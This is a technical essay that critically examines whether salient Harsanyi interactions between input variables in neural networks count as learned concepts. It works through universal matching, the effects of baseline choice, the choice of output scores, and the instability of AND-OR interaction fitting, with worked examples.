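# Do salient interactions between input variables count as the concepts a neural network encodes?

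## What the claim says and why the formula alone cannot prove it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the function gives useful outputs, such as the right class for an image or a plausible next word for a sentence. The trained function is hard to interpret because its intermediate results are long lists of numbers, few of which match anything a person would name. Researchers who want to explain a particular output therefore often ignore these intermediate results and look at how the output changes when they remove parts of the input. They compute interactions from these comparisons. An interaction is a group of input parts, together with the effect the group has on the output beyond the effects of its smaller subgroups.

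A research group led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has built a theory of neural networks based on interactions. For a given input, the network's output equals a sum of effects, one for each group of input parts. Most of these effects are close to zero and a few are large, and the researchers hold that the few large ones are the concepts the network has learned. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) illustrates this with the sentence "he is a green hand". A green hand is a beginner, which neither word means alone, so a network that has learned the idiom should show a large effect for the pair.

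The wording has since shifted. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, prefer "primitive inference patterns" to "concepts". They locate these patterns in the network as a whole, whereas other work looks for the roles of single neurons or small circuits. For language models, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, treat each interaction as a phrase that the model uses. In one of their prompts, the words "strong" and "spatial" together add 0.87 to the score of "variation" as the next word.

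The claim combines a theorem with an empirical claim, and the two are easy to confuse. The theorem, which has a short proof, is that the interaction effects add up to the network's output. It does not support the empirical claim that the large effects identify units the network actually uses.

### Input variables, masking and the output

The researcher starts with one input, called the sample, and divides it into n parts called input variables. A variable may be a word, a patch of an image, or the front wheel in a 3D scan of a motorbike. The researcher can keep each variable or mask it, which means replacing it with a fixed baseline value so that it counts as absent. For a column of a data table, the baseline value is usually the column's average over the dataset, and for a word it is a list of numbers meant to carry no information. A sample with n variables has 2^n masked versions, including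 the one with everything kept and the one with everything masked, so a sample of five words has 32 versions and a sample of ten has 1,024.

The method also needs the output to be a single number, v. For a classifier, v is usually the log odds of the correct class, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the classifier assigns to that class. The log odds are zero when p is one half, grow without limit as p approaches one, and fall without limit as p approaches zero. For a language model, p is the probability of the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

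Let x_T be the sample with every variable outside the set T masked. Running the network on x_T for every possible T gives a table of 2^n numbers v(x_T). Everything below depends only on that table. Choosing different variables, baseline values or output scores would change the table and therefore the interactions.

### The effect of a group

The kind of interaction on which the claim rests is the AND interaction, which acts only when every variable in the group is present. The effect of a group S is

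I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(x_T)

The sum runs over all subsets T of S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The output for T is added if T leaves out an even number of the variables in S and subtracted if it leaves out an odd number.

In a made-up example, v measures how strongly a network associates the phrase "green hand" with the meaning "beginner". The value of v is 0 with both words masked, 0.2 with only "green" present, 0.1 with only "hand" present, and 2.0 with both present.

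| Group | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 |
| green | 0.2 − 0 | 0.2 |
| hand | 0.1 − 0 | 0.1 |
| green, hand | 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 | 1.7 |

Separately the two words account for 0.3 of the final score. The other 1.7 appears only when both are there, and masking either word removes it. Effects can also be negative. Had the network given 0.25 for the two words together, the pair's effect would have been −0.05, because the words would then partly repeat each other. (The researchers later added OR interactions, which act when at least one variable of the group is present, to describe this sort of redundancy.)

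For larger groups, the formula also subtracts whatever the smaller groups within them already explain. For three variables a, b and c, it is v(abc) − v(ab) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v(∅), where each bracket lists the variables kept.

The effect of a group depends only on versions of the sample in which everything outside the group is masked. Computing the effect of "green" and "hand" in the five-word sentence requires running the network on four inputs, all with "he", "is" and "a" masked. If the pair matters more in the full sentence than it does alone, the difference appears in the effects of larger groups, such as "a green hand".

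### Why the sum always comes out right

Take any masked version and let U be the set of variables it keeps. The AND interactions that act on it are the groups lying wholly inside U. The claim is that their effects add up to v(x_U). Putting in the definition of I(S) and swapping the order of the two sums gives

Σ_{S ⊆ U} I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ U} v(x_T) · Σ_{S: T ⊆ S ⊆ U} (−1)^(|S| − |T|)

The inner sum counts the sets between T and U, with alternating signs. If U has k more variables than T, there are C(k, m) ways to choose a set with m extra variables, so the inner sum is Σ_m C(k, m)(−1)^m. By the binomial theorem this equals (1 − 1)^k, which is zero unless k = 0, meaning T = U. Every output except v(x_U) therefore cancels, which completes the proof.

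This property is called universal matching. In the example, the four effects sum to 2.0 when both words are present, and the effects of the empty group and "green" sum to 0.2 when only "green" is present. Only one assignment of AND effects has this property. The empty group's effect must be v(x_∅), which fixes the effect of each single variable. Those effects then fix the effects of pairs, and so on for larger groups.

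It is worth asking where the proof used the fact that v came from a trained neural network. It never did. Any 2^n numbers will serve. Here are the first eight digits of π, written in as the "outputs" for three variables:

| Variables kept | "Output" | Effect of that group |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 3 |
| a | 1 | −2 |
| b | 4 | 1 |
| c | 1 | −2 |
| a, b | 5 | 3 |
| a, c | 9 | 10 |
| b, c | 2 | 0 |
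| a, b, c | 6 | −7 |

The last column adds up to 6, the output with every variable kept. The groups inside {a, c} add up to 3 − 2 − 2 + 10 = 9, the output with only a and c kept, and the other rows match too. The interaction between a and c is large, but nobody would call it a concept.

The table has 2^n outputs and the formula returns 2^n effects, and each list can be computed from the other. Lou and colleagues call this step a Möbius transform, and it resembles giving the same position in a different coordinate system. The effects would add up to the outputs for any network, so the fact that they do is no evidence of concepts.

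Li and Zhang themselves raise the worry that the effect I(S) may be "just a mathematical transformation", and they set out to learn whether it is more than "a mathematical game without clear meanings".

### From dividends to concepts

The formula predates its use on neural networks and comes from cooperative game theory, which studies players who can form coalitions of known worth. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) traces the history. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley showed that for any list of coalition worths, exactly one set of coefficients adds up to them in this way. The economist John Harsanyi first interpreted those coefficients as dividends in 1959. A coalition's dividend is the gain or loss it has to distribute beyond the dividends of the smaller coalitions inside it. The papers on neural networks cite his later treatment, *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person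 cooperative game* (Harsanyi, 1963). In that setting, dividends are a way to divide up a total, and they work equally well whatever produced it.

The Shapley value, a common measure of how much a single input variable matters, splits each group's effect equally among its members and gives each variable the sum of its shares. In the example, "green" receives 0.2 + 0.85 = 1.05 and "hand" receives 0.1 + 0.85 = 0.95. A reader can't tell from these two scores that most of the output depends on having both words.

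*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* moved from dividends to concepts. A DNN is a deep neural network, one with many layers. Ren, Li and colleagues posted the paper in 2021 under the title *Towards Axiomatic, Hierarchical, and Symbolic Explanation for Deep Models* and published it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023. Their example is "sit down and take it easy", in which "take", "it" and "easy" jointly mean "calm down".

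They arrange the interactions of one sample as a three-layer graph. The bottom layer has a node for each input variable, with value 1 if the variable is present and 0 if it is masked. The middle layer has a node for each group of variables, which switches on when all the group's variables are present. The top node adds up the effects of the groups that are on. They call this a causal graph, but note that the causality runs from the network's input to its output and need not match any causes in the world that produced the data.

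Their main theorem, universal matching, states that with Harsanyi dividends as the effects, the graph gives the same output as the network on all 2^n masked versions. From this they take the large step of concluding that the graph encodes the same logic as the network. The appendix proves the theorem and the uniqueness of the effects by the counting argument above, without using any property of networks. The digits of π also have a graph of this kind, with eight nodes in the middle layer. The theorem establishes that two functions agree on a particular set of inputs, but leaves open how either computes its outputs.

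The uniqueness of the dividends does not prove the claim either. They are the only exact solution if every term has to be an AND, but other exact decompositions exist if OR terms are also allowed. Zhang and colleagues now acknowledge that AND and OR interactions are not the only possible representation of what a network computes, and they describe their method as projecting the network's patterns onto the space of interactions.

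Ren and colleagues also prove that the dividends satisfy seven axioms. Most are basic consistency rules, such as that adding two models' outputs adds their effects. One axiom supports the claim more directly: if a function's output is c when all the variables in a set T are present and zero otherwise, the formula assigns c to T and zero to every other group. So if a function actually consists of AND terms, the formula finds them. For y = x1x3 + x3x4x5 + x4x6, with every x equal to 1 when present and 0 when masked, it assigns an effect of 1 to each of the three products and zero to every other group.

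They also checked this on trained networks. They built functions from known AND and OR terms, trained two five-layer networks to reproduce them, and took as many of the largest effects as there were true terms. The overlap between these effects and the true terms (the groups in both sets, divided by the groups in either) averaged 0.97 for one network and 0.98 for the other. The Shapley interaction index, an older measure of how variables combine, reached 0.87 and 0.90. This is a respectable check on the method, though it assumes that a network trained to imitate a function contains that function's terms. It doesn't show whether a network trained on photographs or ordinary text consists of such terms.

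### Four requirements for a concept

Mingjie Li was joint first author of the causal-graph paper, so the doubts that Li and Zhang published in 2023 came from inside the research group. To address them, Li and Zhang looked for properties that an arbitrary table of numbers would probably lack. They argue that if a network has learned concepts, its interactions should meet four requirements.

A few interactions should account for the output on any one sample. Li and Zhang justify this by Occam's razor and the ordinary idea that symbolic knowledge consists of a small number of explicit units. A comparison with random outputs gives a firmer reason. Suppose the outputs on the masked versions of a sample were independent random numbers with the same spread. I(S) adds and subtracts 2^|S| of them, so its typical size is 2^(|S|/2) times theirs, which is twice as large for a pair and 32 times as large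 for a group of ten. With ten variables, most of the 1,024 effects would then exceed 5% of the largest one, a common cut-off for calling an interaction salient. If a few dozen effects instead reproduce a network's outputs on all 1,024 masked versions, those outputs have structure that random numbers lack.

Lou and colleagues say an ideal primitive pattern should explain the model's score accurately, make sense to a reader, and be sparse, meaning that few such patterns are needed. The full set of effects is accurate for any function, so accuracy is informative only when a small subset achieves it.

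Sparsity alone proves little. A weighted sum of ten variables has at most ten nonzero effects besides the constant, so it is very sparse, but it contains no interactions between variables.

The same interactions should also recur across samples of a class. Li and Zhang reason that if every motorbike yielded its own unrelated set of salient groups, those groups would probably be noise. Each sample has its own table of outputs, and the formula does not link the tables. Suppose scans of motorbikes are all cut into the same nine parts, which gives 512 possible groups. If each scan had 40 salient groups drawn at random, two scans would share about three of them. Sharing most of them would require a common cause, and the obvious candidate is something the network has learned about motorbikes. However, small groups may be salient more often than large ones for quite general reasons, which would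 raise the overlap expected by chance and slightly weaken this evidence for the claim.

Another test is whether the same interactions recur across networks trained for the same task. Networks with different starting weights or architectures have no corresponding neurons, so their internals are difficult to compare directly, but the groups of input variables are the same for both. An interaction found in both networks therefore probably reflects the task rather than an accident of one training run. However, the formula is linear, so the difference between two networks' effects is the formula applied to the difference between their outputs. This means that two networks share all their interactions exactly when they respond alike to the masked versions of a sample. Such agreement would be informative, because many masked versions look like nothing in the training data and there is no obvious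 reason for the networks to agree on them. But two quite different internal mechanisms could produce the same behaviour.

The last requirement is discrimination power, which means that when an interaction is salient, it should push the output in the same direction on nearly every sample of a class. For example, the group of light, front wheel and middle frame should consistently raise the output for "motorbike" across scans, or consistently lower it. If the group raised it on half the scans and lowered it on the other half, it would have no stable meaning for the classification, however large its effects. Different interactions on the same scan may still push in opposite directions, and Li and Zhang describe the final classification as the result of that competition. The formula does not guarantee discrimination power either, because it allows an interaction's effect to be positive on one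 sample and negative on another.

Ren and colleagues had already reported sparsity, with 10 to 100 interactions approximating the output of most of their networks. Li and Zhang added the two kinds of recurrence and the consistent direction. They say they cannot prove in theory that networks must learn such concepts, but their tests can fail. When they trained networks on data with some of the labels randomly reassigned, recurrence across samples and discrimination power both fell, while the effects still added up to the output.

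## Choosing the input parts, the masking and the output to explain

All four requirements apply to a table of outputs. To fill in that table, a researcher must choose what counts as a part of the input, what replaces a missing part, and which number to take from the network. Each choice can create a large interaction or remove one.

### Dividing the input into parts

A motorbike from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D computer models, usually enters the network as a cloud of 2,500 points. Treating every point as a variable would require 2^2500 runs of the network, so Li and Zhang use eight to ten variables per sample. For motorbikes, they started with ShapeNet's labels (gas tank, seat, handle, light, wheel and frame), then split the wheels into front and back and the frame into front, middle and back to get nine parts. They also divided faces into nine parts: forehead, two eyes, nose, two cheeks,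 mouth, chin and hair. Labelling by hand is slow, and the samples are small, with 100 motorbikes, 50 faces and 20 birds.

Each further variable doubles the number of runs. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, report how long it takes to extract interactions from two networks at once, with eight to ten variables per sample. The average was 45.14 seconds for two sizes of the language model BERT, 46.61 seconds for the larger language models LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, and 27.15 seconds for two image classifiers. If the time simply doubled with each variable, a ten-word sentence that takes 45 seconds would take about 13 hours at twenty words and 17 days at 25. (The section on sparsity covers methods for inputs with hundreds of variables.)

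A clear advantage of hand-labelled parts is that "front wheel" is the same variable on every motorbike, which the tests of recurrence across samples depend on. But hand-labelling also introduces human concepts before the network has run. Any group of such parts is a list of familiar things, so the resulting interactions are easy to read whatever the network has learned.

Super-pixels avoid this problem because an algorithm forms them from neighbouring pixels of similar colour, so nobody has to draw the parts by hand. Li and Zhang tried them on two networks trained to detect eyeglasses. Most effects were still close to zero, and some of the large ones belonged to groups covering half a face or both eyes. Sparsity does not seem to depend on hand-drawn parts, at least for these networks. However, a super-pixel in one photograph has no exact counterpart in the next. Li and Zhang say that the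 groups recur across photographs, but they illustrate this with pictures and don't report how often it happens.

For images, Zhang and colleagues divide an early layer of the network into a grid of 25 blocks and use the ten with the largest average activation as variables. For language models, they choose ten meaningful words or phrases from each prompt by hand.

A researcher who hand-picks an idiom as a single input variable can't then discover an interaction between its words in the network. If "green hand" is one variable in the earlier example, its effect is 2.0, the sum of the two single-word effects and the pair effect. Merging variables always adds up the effects of the groups that the merger makes indistinguishable.

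Chen and colleagues choose single words at random, skipping pronouns and other words without a clear meaning of their own. Under that rule, "it" could never be a variable, so the method could find at most "take" and "easy" from the causal-graph paper's group of "take", "it" and "easy".

### What happens to everything else

Choosing ten blocks out of 25 leaves fifteen blocks over. Zhang and colleagues leave these unmasked in every version of the image, and Chen and colleagues treat unselected words the same way. The network then sees something closer to a normal image or sentence, which is a real advantage. However, the effects now mean something different. If B is the set of variables left in place, the effect measured for a group S is

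I_B(S) = Σ_{L ⊆ B} I(S ∪ L)

where the effects on the right are those that a full analysis, with every variable open to masking, would give. This follows from universal matching: v(x_{T ∪ B}) is the sum of the effects of all groups inside T ∪ B, and those groups can be sorted by which of the chosen variables they contain.

With fifteen blocks in B, the sum has 32,768 terms. An apparent interaction between two blocks may come from a group of seven, five of them in the background. Large effects may also cancel out, so no interaction appears. The order and sparsity that researchers measure on ten blocks against that background therefore need not hold for the whole image. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their interactions match only the network's inference among the selected variables.

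They also ran a check without any background, making every token a variable. They took sentences of exactly fifteen tokens from a collection of film reviews and ran BERT on all 32,768 masked versions of each. The salient interactions still approximated the outputs well. This is reassuring for short sentences, but a modern prompt may have thousands of tokens.

Zhang and colleagues faced the same limit when one of their analyses needed the whole grid, which would have taken 2^25 (about 34 million) runs per image. They call this intractable, so they merged neighbouring blocks to get thirteen variables, which reduced the number to 8,192 runs per image.

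Li and Zhang handle the background of photographs in another way. They fade it, using

background at strength α = α · (original background) + (1 − α) · (baseline value)

and average each effect over all α from 0 to 1. This is a compromise between deleting the background and keeping it. Because the interaction formula is linear, averaging the effects is the same as applying the formula to averaged outputs. The effects therefore add up to the network's average score over a range of faded backgrounds, which generally differs from its score on the actual photograph.

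### Standing in for an absent part

A network has a fixed set of input slots and needs a value in each one, so an input variable can't be left out the way a player can be left out of a cooperative game.

Li and Zhang replace masked parts with the dataset average for tabular data and for photographs of faces and birds. For handwritten digits they use zero, and for motorbikes they move all the points of a masked part to the centre of the object, which destroys the part's shape. Language models represent each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, and Zhang and colleagues replace a masked word's embedding with a fixed one. These are all reasonable ways to represent a missing part, but they can lead to very different interactions.

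Suppose v = x1 · x2 and both inputs equal 1 in the sample. If masking replaces each input with a baseline value b, the output is b² with both masked, b with one masked, and 1 with neither masked. The formula then gives each single variable an effect of b(1 − b) and the pair an effect of (1 − b)².

| Baseline value | Empty group | x1 | x2 | x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
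| −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The function is the same in every row, and each row adds up to 1, its output on the sample. With a baseline of 0, the function looks like a pure AND. With 0.5, each variable alone seems to matter exactly as much as the pair does, and with −1, each variable alone seems to lower the output.

In the last row the baseline equals the sample's own values, so masking changes nothing and both variables look irrelevant. This can happen in practice when the baseline is each variable's average. If a person in a data table is exactly the average age, every interaction involving age is zero, however heavily the network relies on age.

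Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, argue that the right baseline is the one that yields the fewest salient interactions. The paper also comes from Zhang's group and appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023. Their argument starts from functions that multiply terms of the form (x_j − δ_j). Setting any variable to its δ_j makes the whole product zero, so with those baselines the formula finds a single interaction. They prove that if m variables have the wrong baseline, the formula can find up to 2^m interactions, most of them among subsets of the original group.

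In their example, a network recognises a bird's head from the forehead, eyes and beak together. If masking only blurs the forehead, part of the combined effect remains, and the formula assigns it to the eyes and beak. Masking can also add patterns to the image, as when three blacked-out regions side by side form a black line, which the network may treat as a feature.

The comparison of baselines used 20 handwritten digits from MNIST and 20 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, each divided into an 8 × 8 grid. Random cells were masked, and the score was the total strength of the interactions in the masked image, minus the strength that white noise produces, as a fraction of the strength in the original. A lower fraction is better, because masking should remove interactions without creating new ones.

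| Stand-in for masked cells | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Dataset average | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values predicted from the visible cells | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline values | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The zero baseline did worst on digits. By this measure, the partly masked digits had more interaction strength than the originals. Yet Li and Zhang use zero for digits, as do Chen and colleagues. On photographs the dataset average did worst, which Ren and colleagues attribute to grey patches forming new edges. No simple baseline did well on both. The best method was Ren and colleagues' own, but it works by minimising interactions, which is close to the criterion it was scored on.

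Searching directly for the baselines with the fewest salient interactions would take too much computation. The method instead penalises the effects of small groups, since a wrong baseline tends to break a large group into smaller ones. The researchers tested it on 100 artificial functions with known baselines, and it found between 98.1% and 98.7% of those baselines. However, the true baselines were all 0 or 1, and any learned value on the correct side of 0.5 counted as a success.

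In the causal-graph paper, Ren and colleagues use a more cautious version, starting from the dataset average and letting each baseline move by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. On 20 samples from a dataset about detecting television commercials, even this small adjustment reduced the number of strong interactions. They say that sparsity depends on the baseline as well as on the network, and that how to define the best baseline is an open problem.

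Simplicity of the description is a sensible criterion for choosing baselines, but it can't be the only one. If each sample could have its own baselines, setting them equal to the sample would give the simplest description, but it would remove every interaction and explain nothing. Learning one set of baselines for many samples prevents this.

The claim about concepts also treats sparsity as evidence that the network has learned a few definite units, but this evidence is weaker if the researcher chose the baselines to produce sparsity. A fair test would be to choose baselines in the same way for an untrained network, or one trained on random labels, and check whether the properly trained network is still sparser.

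### Inputs unlike anything in training

Image classifiers aren't normally trained on faces with a grey rectangle over the nose, so a classifier's output on such a picture may reflect the rectangle as much as the missing nose. Every method that masks inputs has this problem, but the interaction formula makes it worse.

The output v(x_T) contributes to the effect of each of the 2^(n − |T|) groups that contain T, where n is the number of variables. With ten variables, the unmasked sample contributes only to the effect of all ten together, while the completely masked sample contributes to all 1,024 effects. The inputs that least resemble the training data therefore have the most influence on the effects.

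Suppose the fully masked image forms a shape that raises the score by 1, and the shape disappears as soon as any part is restored. This would raise the effect of every group with an even number of variables by 1 and lower the effect of every other group by 1. If real effects were about that size, hundreds of groups would look salient. Zhang's group reports sparse interactions, which suggests that such abrupt distortions are uncommon, at least for the baselines they used. A distortion that built up gradually as more parts were masked could affect only a few small groups, so sparsity would not rule it out.

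Ren and colleagues dispute that odd-looking masks must be bad. They argue that different networks use different features, so an input that looks strange to a person need not trigger anything strange in a given network. In support, they report that white noise, which looks very odd, triggers far fewer salient interactions than ordinary images do. This is a fair point against judging masks by eye, but it doesn't show that a particular mask is harmless, and the results for zero and average baselines suggest that many are harmful.

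Researchers outside the group have proposed more natural replacements, two of which appear in the comparison above. Blurring avoids hard edges but leaves the coarse shapes and colours, so it doesn't fully remove the part. The other method fills the masked part with values that are likely given the visible parts. It did much better than the simple baselines on photographs, and in principle it keeps every input realistic.

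Realistic replacements, however, can assign an effect to a variable the network ignores. Suppose two variables are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and a network outputs x1 and ignores x2. The sample is again (1, 1). With both variables masked, the average output is 0.5. With only x2 visible, the method fills in x1 as 1 to match, so the output is 1. The effects are then 0.5 for x1, 0.5 for x2 and −0.5 for the pair. Filling in x1 independently of x2 gives the correct effects, 0.5 for x1 and zero for the other two, but it requires running the network on combinations such as (0, 1) that never occur in the data. A researcher has to choose between unrealistic inputs and effects that mix the network's behaviour with correlations in the data.

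Another remedy is to use a stand-in that appeared in the network's training inputs. For BERT, this could be the special mask marker, since BERT was trained partly to predict the words hidden behind it. Chen and colleagues give a different example, the embedding of the marker that opens every BERT input. One could also retrain an image classifier on masked pictures, but the explanation would then describe the retrained classifier and not the original.

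Zhang and colleagues mask inside the network, replacing the values of a block in an early layer with a fixed list of numbers. Later layers therefore never receive features computed from a grey square. But each value in that early layer is computed from a small neighbourhood of pixels, so traces of a masked block remain in the blocks next to it.

### Which output to explain

Zhang's group usually uses log odds, but other scores are common too. Li and Zhang mention earlier work that used the probability itself or the training loss. Chen and colleagues use log odds for text, but for digits they use the logit, the score the network gives a class before converting all the scores into probabilities. In *HarsanyiNet*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) design a network whose internal units are AND interactions, and they also explain its output for the correct class directly.

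Converting log odds into probabilities changes the interactions, because the formula adds and subtracts scores and the conversion is nonlinear. It doesn't change which of two masked inputs scores higher. In the made-up cases below, a and b are two parts of an input.

| Case | Score | Neither | a | b | Both | Pair effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Log odds | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | Probability | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |
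| 2 | Log odds | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Probability | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 3 | Log odds | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 2.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Probability | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0 |

In cases 1 and 2, each part adds 2 to the log odds whether or not the other is present. On the probability scale, the parts seem to repeat each other in case 1 and to reinforce each other in case 2, only because the starting points differ. In case 3, the parts interact in log odds but not in probability.

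The best argument for log odds is that when two pieces of evidence are independent given the answer, their contributions to the log odds add up. A network that combines two such clues correctly will therefore show no interaction between them on this scale, as most people would want. Probabilities also have a ceiling, as in case 1, and that ceiling produces negative interactions.

But log odds exaggerate differences between probabilities close to 0 or 1. Moving from a probability of 0.999 to 0.999999 adds 6.9 to the log odds, as much as moving from 0.5 to 0.999. When a network is very confident, a salient interaction may therefore reflect a change in the prediction that is too small to matter in practice.

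The logit avoids both the ceiling and this stretching, but it ignores the competing classes. If two words raise the logit of every possible next token by 1 only when both are present, the model's probabilities don't change, but the logit shows a pair effect of 1, while the log odds show none. However, log odds can show interactions that arise only from the competition between classes. Suppose the correct class has two rivals, all three logits start at 0, and each of two words lowers a different rival's logit by 3. No logit contains an interaction, but the pair effect on the log odds is 1.7, because lowering one rival's logit helps little while the other's is still 0. It is debatable whether this counts as something the network has learned about the pair of words.

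With language models, the researcher must also choose which next token to score. Chen and colleagues score the word the model rates most likely, and lengthen each prompt until the next word in the text has a clear meaning of its own. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how models predict words like "the" and "of", which make up much of ordinary text.

Varying the output takes little extra compute. Once the network has run on all the masked versions, a researcher can compute log odds, probabilities and logits from the same runs and see which interactions stay large on every scale. A different baseline or set of parts requires running the network again.

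## Computing the interactions and checking that they are stable

Once the researcher has fixed the parts, the baseline values and the output, arithmetic gives a single set of AND effects. But since 2023, Zhang's group has usually added OR interactions, and many sets of AND and OR effects can match the same table of outputs exactly. The group uses a fitting procedure to choose among them, so the list of "concepts" depends partly on how well that procedure works.

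### OR interactions

A review that calls a film "boring and disappointing" would be about as negative with only one of those words. To use made-up numbers, let v score how positive the review is, with a value of 0 when both words are masked and −2 when either or both are present. The AND effects are −2 for "boring", −2 for "disappointing" and +2 for the pair. The +2 corrects for counting the same complaint twice and doesn't mean that the two words together praise the film.

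Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, use these two words to introduce the OR interaction, which acts when at least one variable in the group is present. Its effect is

I_or(S) = −Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(x_{N∖T})

where N is the set of all variables and N∖T is what remains after taking out T. For the pair, this gives −[(−2) − (−2) − (−2) + 0] = −2. For each single word, it gives the output with both words minus the output with only the other word, which is zero. One OR effect replaces three AND effects.

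An OR interaction switches off only when every variable in its group is absent, so it amounts to an AND over absences. The equivalence is exact if we treat the baseline values as the sample and the original words as the values used for masking. Masking T in the original setup then means keeping T in the new one, and the OR formula becomes the AND formula with a minus sign. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. The sign flips because an OR effect of −2 between two words is the same as a constant −2 plus an effect of +2 when both words are absent.

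The swap also means that an OR effect, unlike an AND effect, compares versions of the sample that keep everything outside the group. The intact sample therefore contributes to every OR effect, and the fully masked sample contributes only to the constant and the OR effect of all the variables together. OR effects of small groups are thus less vulnerable to the strange inputs discussed in the previous section.

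OR effects alone can reproduce all the outputs, and Li and Zhang prove that only one set of them does. So every table of outputs has one exact description made of ANDs and another made of ORs.

### Splitting the output and fitting the split

Lou and colleagues justify mixing the two types on the grounds that a network's logic is often too complex for either type to describe compactly. The usual method splits the output for each masked version into two parts:

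v_and(x_T) = 0.5 · v(x_T) + γ_T

v_or(x_T) = 0.5 · v(x_T) − γ_T

The researcher applies the AND formula to the first part and the OR formula to the second. The two parts add up to v whatever value each γ_T takes. With n variables, 2^(n+1) effects are used to match only 2^n outputs, so many different sets of effects match the same outputs.

The method chooses the γ values that minimize the sum of the absolute values of all the effects. In the film example, setting every γ to zero gives AND effects of −1, −1 and 1 and an OR effect of −1, so the sum is 4. Setting γ_T = −0.5 · v(x_T) moves the whole output to the OR side and lowers the sum to 2. Setting γ_T = 0.5 · v(x_T) leaves only AND effects and raises the sum to 6.

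This is a version of the lasso, which penalises the total size of the coefficients and so tends to set many of them to exactly zero. Directly minimising the number of nonzero effects would be much harder computationally. In their earlier paper on symbolic concepts, Li and Zhang call using OR interactions a "trick" for making the list sparser.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the full procedure with the six-token sentence "A stitch in time saves nine". The steps for a single network are as follows.

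1. Run the network on all 64 masked versions of the sentence and record the log odds of the correct label each time.
2. Choose a starting value for each of the 64 γs.
3. Split the 64 outputs and apply the two formulas, which gives 64 AND effects and 64 OR effects.
4. Add up the absolute values of the effects and adjust the γs slightly to reduce the sum.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the sum stops falling.
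6. Keep the effects whose absolute value exceeds a threshold.

Universal matching holds at every step of the fitting, even at the random starting values, so a perfect match between the effects and the network's outputs does not show that the fitting has finished.

Most versions also include a small error term, which lets each output move a little before it is split into interactions. This avoids adding interactions just to explain tiny irregularities. The 2023 technical note suggests a limit of 5% of |v(x) − v(x_∅)|, the difference between the output on the intact sample and on the fully masked one. Chen and colleagues lowered this to 2%. With the 2% limit, if masking everything changes the log odds by 5, each output may move by up to 0.1.

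Zhang and colleagues state the problem more directly in their 2026 paper. They treat the effects themselves as the unknowns and minimise the same sum, while requiring the effects to reproduce every masked output to within a tolerance. This is the earlier problem in different variables, except that the tolerance is now 2% of the average change in output between intact and fully masked samples. If the average change is 10, the tolerance is 0.2 for every sample, including one whose output changes by only 1. For that sample, the error can be as large as a fifth of the change.

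### Different answers from the same network

Chen and colleagues show how the two types of interaction can stand in for each other with a toy function of five variables, each 1 if present and 0 if masked:

f = x1∧x2∧x3 + x2∧x3 + x3∧x4 + x4∨x5

Here ∧ means AND and ∨ means OR. As written, f has three AND interactions and one OR interaction. But x4∨x5 equals x4 + x5 − x4∧x5, so f also equals a sum of six AND interactions. Both descriptions are exact for all 32 masked versions, so we can't tell from the outputs which one is right.

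In this case, minimising the sum of absolute effects selects the first description, whose sum is 4, over the second, whose sum is 6. No description can have a sum below 4, because f rises from 0 to 4 as the variables appear, and only the first description has a sum of exactly 4.

The method did much worse on real networks. Chen and colleagues took BERT models trained to classify film reviews and fitted the same sentence twice, each time drawing the starting γs from a standard normal distribution. They compared the 100 strongest AND interactions from the two fits, then did the same for the OR interactions.

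| Model | Shared AND interactions | Shared OR interactions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

They summarise this as an overlap of only 21%, which is the highest of the four figures. They describe the test for a single sentence, but the overlap between two lists of 100 must be a whole-number percentage, so the figures are presumably averages over several sentences. With ten variables there are 1,024 possible groups, so two random lists of 100 would share about ten. The lists of AND interactions from BERT-base shared barely more than that.

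Lists of 100 are admittedly too long for this purpose. Zhang and colleagues find between about 10 and 80 salient interactions per sample, counting both types, so many of the 100 places must have gone to interactions with effects near zero, whose ranking means little. But this can't easily explain the whole disagreement. If 20 AND interactions had been stable and the other 80 places had been filled at random, the overlap would have been about 26%, more than in any of the four comparisons. Chen and colleagues also show the five strongest interactions from two fits of BERT-large to one sentence, and these differ too.

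The sum has no separate local minima, which contradicts their explanation that the fits ended in two local minima with similar sums. Every effect is a linear function of the γs, so its absolute value is convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global one, and if two points both reach the minimum, so does every point on the line segment between them. Adding an error term with fixed limits doesn't change this. So either several solutions tie for the lowest sum, or at least one of the fits stopped before reaching it.

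Ties do exist, and the simplest involve single variables. An AND of one variable is the same as an OR of one variable, so the fit can divide a word's effect between the two lists in any proportion. This is harmless if the researcher adds the two parts together before counting.

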